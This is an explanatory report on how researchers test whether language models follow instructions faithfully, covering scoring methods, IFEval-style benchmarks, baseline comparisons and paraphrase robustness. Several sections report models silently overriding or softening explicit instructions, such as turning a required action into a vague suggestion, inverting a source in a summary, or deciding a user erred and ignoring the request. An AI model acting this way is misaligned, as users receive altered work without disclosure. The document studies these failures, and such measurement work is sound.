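# Instruction-fidelity testing of language models: checking that outputs keep what was asked for and do not change its meaning

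## What instruction fidelity is and how a test of it works

Instruction fidelity is the degree to which a language model's output satisfies each requirement of an instruction as intended. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. A requirement is any separately checkable part of the instruction, such as a named section, a count, a format or a prohibition. Researchers test for fidelity because fluent, well-organised text can hide a missing part or a changed meaning, and a reader who trusts the text may never compare it with the request.

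Most of the literature uses the term "instruction following". In robotics, *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines "fidelity" as satisfying the conditions in the instruction, including conditions on how the robot does the job. Suppose a user tells a robot to carry a bottle with its left arm around the left side of a divider. If the robot delivers the bottle with its right arm, it has completed the task but has not followed the instruction. *RoboInF* therefore scores task success and constraint satisfaction separately, each as 0 or 1, and then computes a joint score that is 1 only when both are 1. The same distinction applies to text, since a report can be good as a report and still not be what the user asked for.

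### An incident report and four ways to get it wrong

Suppose an engineer at an online shop has rough notes on an outage and asks a model to turn them into an incident report. The report must have five sections in this order: Summary, Timeline, Cause, Impact, Actions. The last section must list exactly the three actions in the notes, each with its owner and date. The report must also quote the error message verbatim.

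In the notes, the message reads "PoolError: 40 of 40 connections in use, gave up after 30 s". The actions are to switch off automatic retries in the checkout software (Dana Okafor, 12 March), raise the connection limit to 120 (Tomasz Zielinski, 14 March), and add an alert at 80% of the limit (Mei Lin, 20 March).

One answer has only four sections. It leaves out the impact section without saying so, which is a silent omission. If the model had added a line such as "the notes give no figures for impact, so this section is missing", the requirement would still be unmet, but the engineer would know that the section was missing.

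Another answer has all five sections, but its first action is "Consider reviewing retry behaviour in the checkout software". Dana Okafor could do that in ten minutes without turning off the retries. This report uses the term "reinterpretation drift" for output that answers a changed version of the request, in this case a softened one.

A third answer lists "the team" as the owner of every action, as many incident reports do. This is generic substitution, which means giving plausible, standard content in place of the specific content the engineer asked for.

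The fourth answer replaces the error message with "the database ran out of available connections". That is true and arguably easier to read, but it doesn't help a colleague who wants to search the logs for the exact string.

### Competence, accuracy and quality are different things

All four answers would look like decent reports at a glance, so it helps to distinguish fidelity from three properties that people easily mistake for it.

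A model may be able to do a task but not do it the way the user asked. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions and told them to choose a wrong option. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model still chose the right option for about 96% of the questions it had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. A test that scored only for right answers would have counted these responses as successes, even though they didn't follow the instruction.

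Something similar happens with agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent benchmark, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the end state and the final response but violated an instruction. *MultiVerse* adds behavioural instructions to tasks that a reference model could already solve, so its design accounts for much of that share.

Instruction fidelity is separate from factual accuracy. If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Sydney" is false but follows the format, while a paragraph on the history of Canberra may be true but does not. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions internally, uses a measure called "instructional accuracy" that counts any answer of the requested type, even a wrong one.

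Fidelity can conflict with accuracy in summaries. A summary that corrects its source without saying so is more accurate about the world but less faithful to the request. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that a summariser should report a controversial claim as written, and that a system extracting clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge. They also accept a faithful summary with a separate, explicit disclaimer, so reporting a claim doesn't require endorsing it.

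General quality is harder to separate from fidelity, because a well-made answer tends to get a high score even when it leaves out something the user asked for. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a user who wants a competitor analysis for business clients and gets a sound analysis aimed at the wrong audience. Peng used a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's output meets a requirement. The judge gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and also scored how much of each part of the user's specification the output kept.

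Among the Chinese-language outputs, 25.7% got the full overall mark of 5 while scoring below 0.8 out of 1 on the parts, as did 58.6% of the English ones. Most of these outputs didn't disobey any instruction, since Peng had deleted one part of the specification from seven of every eight prompts before the model saw them. But the results show that a single overall mark often doesn't reflect that something specific is missing, whatever the reason.

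### From instruction to score

To test fidelity, the tester splits the instruction into requirements, collects the model's answer, checks each requirement separately rather than giving the whole answer a single mark, and then combines the verdicts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states the core of this procedure in symbols. A model *F* turns a prompt *x* into an output *y* = *F*(*x*), and the test checks whether *y* satisfies a set of constraints *C* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₘ} that the prompt contains.

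The incident report splits fairly naturally into seven requirements. A program can check six of them from the output, given the names, dates and error message from the notes. Such requirements are called verifiable constraints. A program can find a heading, count the items in a list or search for an exact string, although simple searches can fail on real outputs. The seventh requirement depends on meaning. The tester needs a person or a judge model, which can itself be wrong, to decide whether "consider reviewing retry behaviour" is the same action as "switch off automatic retries".

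Suppose the engineer's team sends the same kind of request for five incidents. Four of the reports fail in the four ways above, and the fifth is sound.

| Requirement | Checked by | Report 1: section missing | Report 2: action softened | Report 3: "the team" | Report 4: error summarised | Report 5: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sections are present | program | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
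| The sections present are in the stated order | program | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| There are exactly three actions | program | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Each action is the one in the notes | judge model | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Each action has its named owner | program | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Each action has its date | program | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The error message appears verbatim | program | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
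| Requirements met | | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The requirement-level score is the share of individual requirements met, which is 31 out of 35 (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 7), or 88.6%. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which every requirement is met. Only the fifth report meets all seven, so this score is 1 out of 5, or 20%.

Both numbers correctly describe the same five reports. If the team wants to send reports out unread, the 20% is the relevant figure, because somebody has to repair the other four. A developer learns more about what goes wrong from the individual rows.

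The gap between the two scores widens as the number of requirements grows. If a model met each requirement with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would meet all seven with probability 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and all of twenty with probability about 0.36. Real failures may not be independent, and if they cluster in the same few answers, the prompt-level score is higher than these figures.

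The requirement-level score also depends on how finely the tester splits the instruction. If each of the five sections counts as its own requirement, each report has eleven requirements instead of seven. The same five reports then score 51 out of 55, or 92.7%, although the reports themselves haven't changed. The prompt-level score stays at 20%. A requirement-level percentage therefore means little without the list of requirements, and comparing two such percentages from different tests is risky.

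The second row of the table involves a smaller decision of the same kind. Report 1 lacks a section, but the order requirement applies only to the sections that are present. Otherwise, one missing section would make the report fail two requirements.

Neither score measures whether the output disclosed a failure, so a tester who cares about disclosure has to record it separately for each unmet requirement. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) makes disclosure part of its standard: a model given a lawful, clear work order should either write what the user requested or clearly separate any suggested changes from the main draft.

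### IFEval and the move away from overall ratings

Checking requirements one by one with a program became common with a benchmark called IFEval, described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Zhou, Lu and colleagues built it at Google because they were dissatisfied with existing ratings. Human raters were slow and expensive, and a second group might not reach the same verdicts. Ratings by another model were only as good as that model. Some instructions were also hard to judge, since there is no clear standard for whether a text has "a funny tone".

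"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" tests only instructions that a program can verify. It lists 25 types, including minimum and maximum word counts, required and forbidden keywords, an exact number of bullet points, output in a fixed data format, text entirely in lowercase, no commas, and a set closing phrase.

Adding such constraints to a task at random would produce contradictions, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. So after adding one to three constraints to each base prompt, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to find illogical combinations and removed them. They then used a model again to vary the phrasing, and checked and edited the prompts by hand, ending up with 541 prompts.

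Even here, it is not always obvious whether the model followed the instruction. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting marks break an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict and a loose version of each score. The strict version checks the output unchanged. The loose version checks eight variants, made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing, and it counts the instruction as followed if any variant passes. The bold postscript passes the loose check. But so can an output that really failed, such as a text that exceeds its word limit only until its first line is removed, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

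Under the strict check in 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, met 83.57% of individual requirements and met every requirement in 76.89% of prompts. Google's much weaker PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07%. The loose check raised these scores by about two to four percentage points.

Little of that room for improvement remains. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, at 95.9%, and by November 2026 a developer had reported almost 97% for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. IFEval now barely distinguishes strong models, although Dong and colleagues found that scores drop when a model has to get several slightly different versions of each prompt right.

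IFEval also leaves most of the incident report untested. Its constraints concern form and surface wording, so a model could satisfy all 25 types while turning "switch off" into "consider reviewing". Later tests check content by writing the requirements as questions, a history that *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) traces. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. AdvancedIF uses 1,645 dialogues written by experts, each with up to 20 criteria, and gives credit only when a judge model finds that all of them are met. GPT-5 averaged 77.9% on AdvancedIF. The prompts are harder in more than one way, since they include long conversations as well as single requests, but a model near the top of IFEval clearly still got a good deal wrong.

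### Several failures under one label

"Reinterpretation drift" is a descriptive label, not an established term. It covers failures that researchers have studied separately under different names.

AlShikh uses "silent instruction override" for cases where a model weakens or alters a clear business instruction, for example on negotiated payment terms, without flagging the change. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish several ways a summary can change its source, including hedging ("confirmed" becomes "claims"), interpretive reframing (the summary presents a factual source as fiction, satire or a hypothetical) and silent inversion (the summary reports the opposite of the source without any signal). Peng describes "shallow compensation", where a model restores the outline of a missing part with standard content that does not match what the user had in mind. Writing "the team" in the owner slot is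 similar, except that the notes included the names. The small models that Farajidizaji and Raina tested fell back on a model default, the answer they usually give when not told otherwise.

Zahraei and colleagues also use the phrase "silent override", but for cases where a model's written reasoning covers structure or style and never whether the source's claim is true. The following chapters use the phrase in a sense closer to AlShikh's, meaning that the model replaces a clear instruction with its own judgement and does not flag it.

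These failures may have different causes, so a model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. Peng's outputs went wrong where the prompt lacked needed information, so the obvious remedy is a fuller prompt, but AlShikh's prompts were already explicit. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, the unfaithful summaries were concentrated among claims that conflicted with something the model firmly held. When asked directly for summaries on contested political or moral questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time.

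## Same task, different instruction: does the model respond to what it was told?

Suppose the engineer asks for incident reports that end with a list of actions, and 90% of the model's reports do. This is weak evidence that the model follows the instruction, because 85% of its reports have the list even when the request doesn't mention it. Incident reports often end this way, so the model usually includes the list by default.

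To find out how much difference the instruction makes, the tester runs the same request with and without it and subtracts:

effect of the instruction = P(feature | asked) − P(feature | not asked)

Each P is the share of outputs that have the feature. Here the effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, or five percentage points. A second model might include the list in 70% of reports when asked and 5% when not asked. It complies less often than the first model, but the instruction has an effect of 65 percentage points.

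The first model is still the better choice if the engineer always wants the list in reports, but the 90% is little evidence that it would leave the list out when told to.

A small effect doesn't prove that the model ignored the instruction, because a default of 85% leaves room for an increase of at most 15 points. The subtraction also gives only the net change, so a 5-point effect could mean that the instruction added the list to twelve reports in a hundred and removed it from seven. When the default is this high, telling the model to leave the list out is a better test.

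### Finding out what a model does unasked

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gives an example of how much a model's defaults can affect whether it follows an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, avoided semicolons in 100% of its responses when told to, but avoided colons in only 65.8%. Both instructions ban one punctuation mark, but this model habitually writes headings such as "Step 1:". Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, did better on colons (96.7%) than on semicolons (83.3%). A model that hardly ever writes semicolons could score 100% on that ban without being told about it.

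In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow rules that oppose their default behaviour. They gave 12 models 60 realistic coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules. They re-ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what the agents did by default, and labelled the rule "against-prior" if it opposed that behaviour. Where they had no such evidence, they assigned the label by judgement. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the against-prior ones. Every model did worse on these, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

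Comparing the against-prior rules with the overall score understates the gap, because the overall score includes those rules, which account for about half of the verdicts. The average gap between the against-prior rules and the remaining rules is about 12 points. The gap was also in the same direction for every model when Huang and colleagues kept only the cases in which all 12 models had a clear pass or fail.

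But each rule had the same label for every model, and the colon example suggests that defaults differ between models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used each model's own answers as the baseline in *ReFormBench*. They first asked 910 questions with no formatting requirements and noted which of 66 features, such as headings or bullet points, each answer had. Then they asked the questions again with three formatting requirements at a time. "No bullet points" required a change only if the model's first answer had bullet points.

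Qwen3.6-27B met 84.05% of the requirements that opposed its plain answer, slightly below the 87.30% it met of those that matched it. Where the requirement opposed the plain answer, that answer lacked a requested feature or had a forbidden one, so most of the 84.05% is probably a response to the instruction. Some of it may be luck, because Gao and colleagues collected only one plain answer per question. A model that uses bullet points half the time could omit them from that answer and then use them by chance when asked to.

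Making a change once is also easier than making it reliably. Kimi K3, the best of ten models, made 80.22% of the changes in every prompt that called for them. For sets of three changes, the figure was 50.02%. Gao and colleagues had removed the easiest prompts, so these rates would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

To estimate both probabilities, the tester needs several outputs per prompt, and the two prompts should differ only in the instruction. *RealControlBench* (2026) builds such pairs by adding a line like "Answer in lowercase" to a question and changing nothing else. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also change outputs, so *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of conflicting personas, includes three paraphrases of one instruction and a condition with no persona. If the instruction's effect is no larger than the differences between paraphrases, it may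 be noise.

### Same input, different objective

The tester can also keep the input fixed and change what the model should do with it. Farajidizaji and Raina's wrong-option test works this way, and they ran two more like it. In one, the normal instruction was to name a text's sentiment and the non-standard instruction was to name the opposite. In the other, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem or return twice the answer. They counted a non-standard instruction as ignored if the model gave the original correct answer.

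On reading comprehension, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the right option 81.1% of the time when told to, and 80.6% of the time when told to choose a wrong one. The same change in instruction lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 95.0% to 4.3%.

A model that can't solve a question may choose a wrong option by mistake and appear obedient. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore also calculated a failure rate using only the questions that the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction:

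IFFR = P(ŷₙₛ = y | ŷₛ = y)

Here *y* is the correct answer, and ŷₛ and ŷₙₛ are the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions. The table gives this rate for one dataset per task, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
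| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

Larger models mostly did better. A model choosing at random would score 25% on the reading questions and 50% on the reviews. The 9-billion-parameter model's 49.9% on the reviews is close to chance, but its rate varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 37 points. It seems to have followed some wordings and ignored others.

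The arithmetic column is weaker evidence. The two smallest models solved fewer than 9% of the 180 problems, so their rates are based on roughly 16 and 11 questions. Any number other than the original answer also counts as a departure, so a low rate doesn't show that the model doubled correctly.

All five models are from the Qwen3.5 family and ran with their reasoning mode off. For the first two tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the first token (the first word or piece of a word that the model would write), so the models could not work out the right answer in writing and then avoid it.

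### Instructions that go against training

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested larger models on 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They wrote instructions that went against habits they had seen in training data, such as tidy formatting, correct spelling and well-commented code. In one prompt, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must write three sentences with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Another prompt has ten easy questions, and the model must get exactly five right.

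OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English, at 75.7%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored lowest, at 30.4%. Doing well on ordinary constraints didn't guarantee doing well on this test. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth here. These are 2025 models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

*Inverse IFEval* doesn't test models without the instructions, so it assumes their default behavior instead of measuring it. This makes scores on different question types harder to compare. In English, the larger Qwen model scored 85.4% on writing code without comments and 21.7% on unconventional formatting. It may have been better at following the instruction about comments, or it may often leave comments out of short programs anyway.

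One of the eight types tests whether the model notices that a question has no correct option, as well as whether it obeys. In one example, a factory's two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose the total for 20 days from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The answer is 1520, and the ideal response points out that every option is wrong. Many models did worst on this type, which lowers their overall score even though choosing one of the options would arguably follow the request more literally.

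### An instruction against a pattern

A model can also pick up a habit from the conversation itself. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 earlier assistant replies that said "EU" and checked how the model answered next.

The first version of the paper covers 13 models. Averaged over all lengths and five pairs of fixed phrases, adherence to the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. In eight further conditions, the models had to write full responses, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French, and adherence ranged from 4% to 70%. The average across models was 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for full responses.

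Camassa and Shiller suspected that the full responses helped either because the model had to engage with the question or because its replies varied. They tested these explanations on three of the models. When the models classified each question in one word, which requires reading it but produces repetitive replies, adherence was 43%, close to the 39% for "USA" against "EU". When they instead wrote a few sentences on a set topic and ignored the question, adherence was 57% and 69% in two versions. Varied output seems to have mattered more than engagement with the question, at least for these models.

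The content of the phrase mattered too. Models followed "I love being helpful" against a pattern of "I hate being helpful" 32% of the time, but the reverse only 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 adhered 87% of the time when the phrase was pro-helpfulness or factually true, and 6% of the time when it was the opposite.

Following the pattern may not always be a failure, since a user who accepts "EU" fifty times may be happy with it. Camassa and Shiller therefore told six models in advance that some of their replies would be forced and that the instruction would still apply afterwards. Five then followed the instruction more often, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −25 to 41, so the overall benefit is uncertain.

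### Small edits that should change the answer

A good model should ignore a typo in a prompt but notice when "maximum" becomes "minimum". Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested for both with 50 problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. They deleted more and more of the text, swapped words such as "max" and "min", or replaced ordinary nouns with technical jargon. They collected 11,853 responses from six models, ran the code on the tests for the original problems, and counted a pass as a return to the original solution.

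About 85% of the programs still passed the original tests when most of the prompt's text was removed, provided that the prompt kept its descriptive function name. When a word was swapped in a way that should have changed the task, 46% still passed those tests. Ismailov and Asanova treat the failure of the other 54% as a sign that the model had adapted.

The models already failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits, so the swaps account for only about 39 to 46 of the 54 points. A program that fails the old tests also doesn't necessarily solve the new problem, since it may be broken.

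A pass doesn't prove that the model ignored the edit either. Some edited problems may have the same solution as the original, and a later swap can undo an earlier one. A leftover function name can also contradict the edited text. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the pass rate after swaps fell from 46% to 34%, so the original name caused at least some of the apparent failures to follow the edits.

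The right response is less clear when the substituted word is jargon. One problem asks for the number of segments of "non-space characters" in a string. When "characters" was changed to "phonemes" (units of speech sound), all six models still split the text at the spaces. Asking the user for clarification might have been the best response, but the prompt required code.

### What reasoning changed

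Letting a model reason before it answers helped a great deal in some of these tests. In Camassa and Shiller's direct comparison, GPT-5.2's adherence rose from 17% to 64% for fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% for full responses. Adherence by Hermes-4 70B, an open model, rose from 2% to 68% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% for full responses.

But reasoning didn't guarantee a correct answer. In one case, Hermes-4 noted that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and concluded that it should answer "USA", but then answered "EU". In another, its reasoning produced reinterpretation drift. It concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, since all the earlier translations were in French, and continued in French.

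On *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B beat the ordinary version by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. On English questions with no correct option, however, the reasoning version scored 5.9% and the ordinary version 34.8%. The two versions are separately released models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

Ismailov and Asanova found no benefit from reasoning. With jargon, reasoning models returned to the original solution 4 points more often than ordinary models. With swapped words, the difference was not significant. The explanations often changed substantially, but the code still passed the old tests. Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning models only on prompts with neutral function names, so the result may not hold for other prompts.

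### Unusual instructions may also be harder

An instruction that goes against a model's habit may also be difficult for other reasons. Doubling an answer adds a calculation, and placing exactly six typos across three sentences requires counting. A low score could reflect the habit or the added difficulty.

Farajidizaji and Raina reduce this confound by using only questions that the model could already solve and counting a failure only when the model returns the original answer. A multiplication error usually gives some other number, so it doesn't count as ignoring the instruction. *MultiVerse* starts from tasks that a reference model could solve, so the tasks are possible, but they may be harder with the extra instruction.

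Camassa and Shiller used a stronger control by swapping the instruction and the pattern. "I hate being helpful" is no harder to write than "I love being helpful", so lack of ability can't explain why models followed the instruction to write one more often than the other.

The comparison in *Harness-IF* is more vulnerable to this problem because its against-prior rules differ from its other rules and may be more demanding. Gao and colleagues' comparison for Qwen3.6-27B also pools different requirements, but their design allows a better comparison across models, since the same requirement can oppose one model's default and match another's. For example, the two small models had opposite results on the colon and semicolon bans, which can't be explained by one ban being harder for both.

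A tester can also ask for the same work in a more ordinary way. For a problem about how many apples are in a box, the tester could ask for twice the answer in one prompt and for the number of apples in two such boxes in another. A model that gets the second right but gives the undoubled number for the first can clearly do the arithmetic.

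## Same request, different wording: does the reading stay stable?

One engineer asks for "exactly three actions, each with its owner and date". Another writes "list the three actions and say who will do each one and by when". The model's two reports may differ in every sentence, but both should list three actions, each with an owner and a date.

In these tests, the tester rewords a request while keeping its meaning the same, or nearly the same, and checks whether the output still meets the requirements. In the previous chapter's tests, a change of objective should have changed the output. A good model has to pass both kinds of test, because a model that ignored its instructions completely would also be unaffected by their wording.

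### Ten versions of each prompt

Dong and colleagues expanded IFEval into a benchmark called IFEval++. They call prompts with closely related intent but small differences "cousin prompts". Each of the 541 cases contains the original prompt and nine cousins, for 5,410 prompts in total. A language model wrote the cousins, three of each of three types. The table shows one cousin of each type for a prompt about sleep.

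| Version | What the prompt asks for | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post on sleeping well, at least 400 words long | At least 400 words |
| Rephrasing | The same post and length, in other words | At least 400 words |
| Distractor addition | The same, plus plain-text paragraphs with a blank line between them | At least 400 words |
| Reconfiguration | The same post, around 450 words long | Around 450 words |

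Some requirements, such as a request for output in JSON (a structured format that other software can read), have no number to adjust. For these, the reconfigured prompt keeps the requirement and changes the task.

Rewriting can introduce contradictions or produce a prompt that no longer matches its scoring program. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check every cousin, giving it the scoring code as part of its instructions. In a test on 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, it caught 2,997. They discarded the cousins it flagged and generated new ones until they had enough. They also repaired some of IFEval's original prompts, including one with instructions to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas.

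### Passing all ten

The score for each case is called reliable@k, where *k* is the number of cousin prompts, including the original:

reliable@k = 1 if all *k* outputs pass, and 0 otherwise

An output passes if it meets every requirement under IFEval's strict check. The benchmark score is the average over all cases. With *k* = 1, it is the ordinary prompt-level score.

Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of four requests. The model passes all ten versions of two requests and nine versions of each of the other two. It has passed 38 of 40 prompts, or 95%, but its reliable@10, the share of requests for which it passes all ten versions, is 2 out of 4, or 50%. If both failures had been on the same request, reliable@10 would have been 75%.

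Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, four of which are in the table. Each middle column shows reliable@4 because it combines the original prompt with three cousins of one type.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
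| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of all the models and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. Relative drops make the difference look bigger because weak models start from a lower score. In percentage points, GPT-5 lost 17.5 and Qwen3-0.6B lost 35.8. Rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten.

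Part of the drop comes from requiring ten passes instead of one, as it does when one prompt has many requirements. If a model passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and the passes were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, even if wording had no effect. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures are probably concentrated in certain cases.

### Ten cousins and ten repeats

A model can also fail by chance when it gets the same prompt several times. The usual measure is pass^k, which counts a prompt as solved only if *k* separate runs all pass. Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times with random variation in word choice switched on, though they had switched it off for the cousin prompts.

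Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten repeats for 85.6% of the prompts, and Qwen3-8B did so for 71.0%. With ten cousins (variants of each prompt) instead of repeats, the figures fell to 71.0% and 58.8%. Changing the prompt therefore exposed failures that repetition did not. But repetition alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 87.6% on the originals to 71.0%, which is more than half the size of its drop with cousins. A tester who reports only the cousin score could blame wording for failures that would also have appeared if the original prompt had been repeated.

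### Some cousins ask for something harder

Rephrasing reduced the performance of GPT-5 and Llama less than the other two changes did. Of the three, only rephrasing is meant to leave the request unchanged. Changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", for example, alters the request, because a 700-word post satisfies only the first. A model could understand both instructions perfectly and still be worse at hitting a target than at exceeding a minimum.

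In a pilot experiment on word counts, Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts with a length requirement into templates. They filled in each template with "at least", "at most" or "around" and every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, which produced 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. "Around" was the hardest wording, but small changes to the number also mattered. Many cases failed when "at most 600" became "at most 610".

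The higher limit can't have made the task harder, since any text that satisfies the old limit also satisfies the new one. But the failures don't prove that the model misread the number, because it wrote a new text for each prompt, and a text close to the limit can fall on either side of it.

Failures also depended on the type of requirement. For six strong models, reliable@10 averaged 3.1 points below accuracy when the requirement was to include a title, but 41.0 points below when it was to write entirely in capitals, where a single lowercase letter counts as a failure. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognising which tokens contain lowercase letters, which would be a problem with carrying out the instruction rather than understanding it.

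Distractors also add a requirement, and the score covers neither that requirement nor the quality of the content, so a response can pass while getting worse in other ways. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, banning one punctuation mark or common word made responses lose 14% to 48% of their comprehensiveness in pairwise comparisons.

Generating several answers and keeping one that passed a program's check made models more reliable on IFEval++, but telling them to follow instructions more carefully did not. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B, whose normal score was only 52.5%, overtook Llama 3.3 70B. This method only works for requirements that a program can check, and models released since GPT-5 may need it less.

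### A paraphrase can lose part of the request

Rephrasing doesn't always preserve meaning. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted between 33% and 92% of machine-written paraphrases, depending on the type of paraphrase and the model that wrote it. They considered more than meaning. When a model replaced "exasperated" with "irritated" and "calm" with "pacify" in a story, one annotator rejected the result as unrealistic and another accepted it.

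A lost word may also explain some of the results in a study of news classification. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) gave eight small open models 4,000 short news articles. The models had to label each article World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech and return a JSON object containing the label, a supporting quotation and three phrases from the text. Each model ran the original prompt and each of three paraphrases three times.

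Qwen2.5-7B gave 94% to 95% of the articles the same label under each paraphrase as under the original prompt. But under two of the paraphrases, a program could extract valid JSON from only a third as many of its outputs.

| Model | Original prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
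| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

Chance doesn't explain Qwen's drop. When Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the original prompt, Qwen produced extractable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the articles.

The original prompt and paraphrase 2 ask for "valid" JSON and say the three phrases must form a "list". Paraphrases 1 and 3 leave out both words, and those are the two Qwen failed on. In one example, it wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that make a list in JSON. The output was still wrong, since the prompt asked for JSON, but Qwen may have been reacting to a real difference between the prompts. Llama's results don't fit this explanation. It failed on paraphrase 2, which has both words, and did well on paraphrase 3, which has neither.

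A model can also fail consistently. Olmo 3 7B, another model, got the same verdict on the full set of output rules in all three runs for 94.5% of the articles, but only 11.7% of its outputs met those rules, so most of the repeated verdicts were failures.

### When the checker is too strict

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar loss of format on a wider range of tasks. They tested five compact models from 2025 on their benchmark, ParaConsist, which has 150 queries with five variants each. Some prompts were closed-form, meaning that the answer should be a bare label or a single choice. Only about 22% of responses to variants of these prompts contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as falling entirely outside the set of possible answers, often as conversational prose.

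They found that task type predicted this collapse better than model choice did. Maiti and Chowdhury found large differences between models but tested only one task.

Findings like these depend heavily on how the program matches answers. Suppose the correct label is "Sports" and a model answers ten paraphrases, four times with "Sports" and six times with "This is a sports story". An exact match scores it at 40%, while a search for the whole word, ignoring capitals, scores it at 100%. If the prompt asked for the label alone, the six sentences are failures of format, but the model still chose the correct label every time. Even a whole-word search misses a correct answer in different words, such as "favourable" for "positive".

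In the news study, 98.6% of Qwen's outputs under the original prompt contained extractable JSON, but only 13.6% contained nothing else. For Falcon3 7B, the figures were 96.8% and 0%.

Strong models can also misread what a task asks for. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated homes, cars and phones. On tasks that required a list of items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.3% of the time, while the older GPT-5.6 Terra passed 85.5%. In 129 of its 132 failed attempts, Astra submitted the correct list along with an extra answer, because it treated an intermediate lookup as a separate question. The extra answers did break the output rules, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that Astra couldn't find the items.

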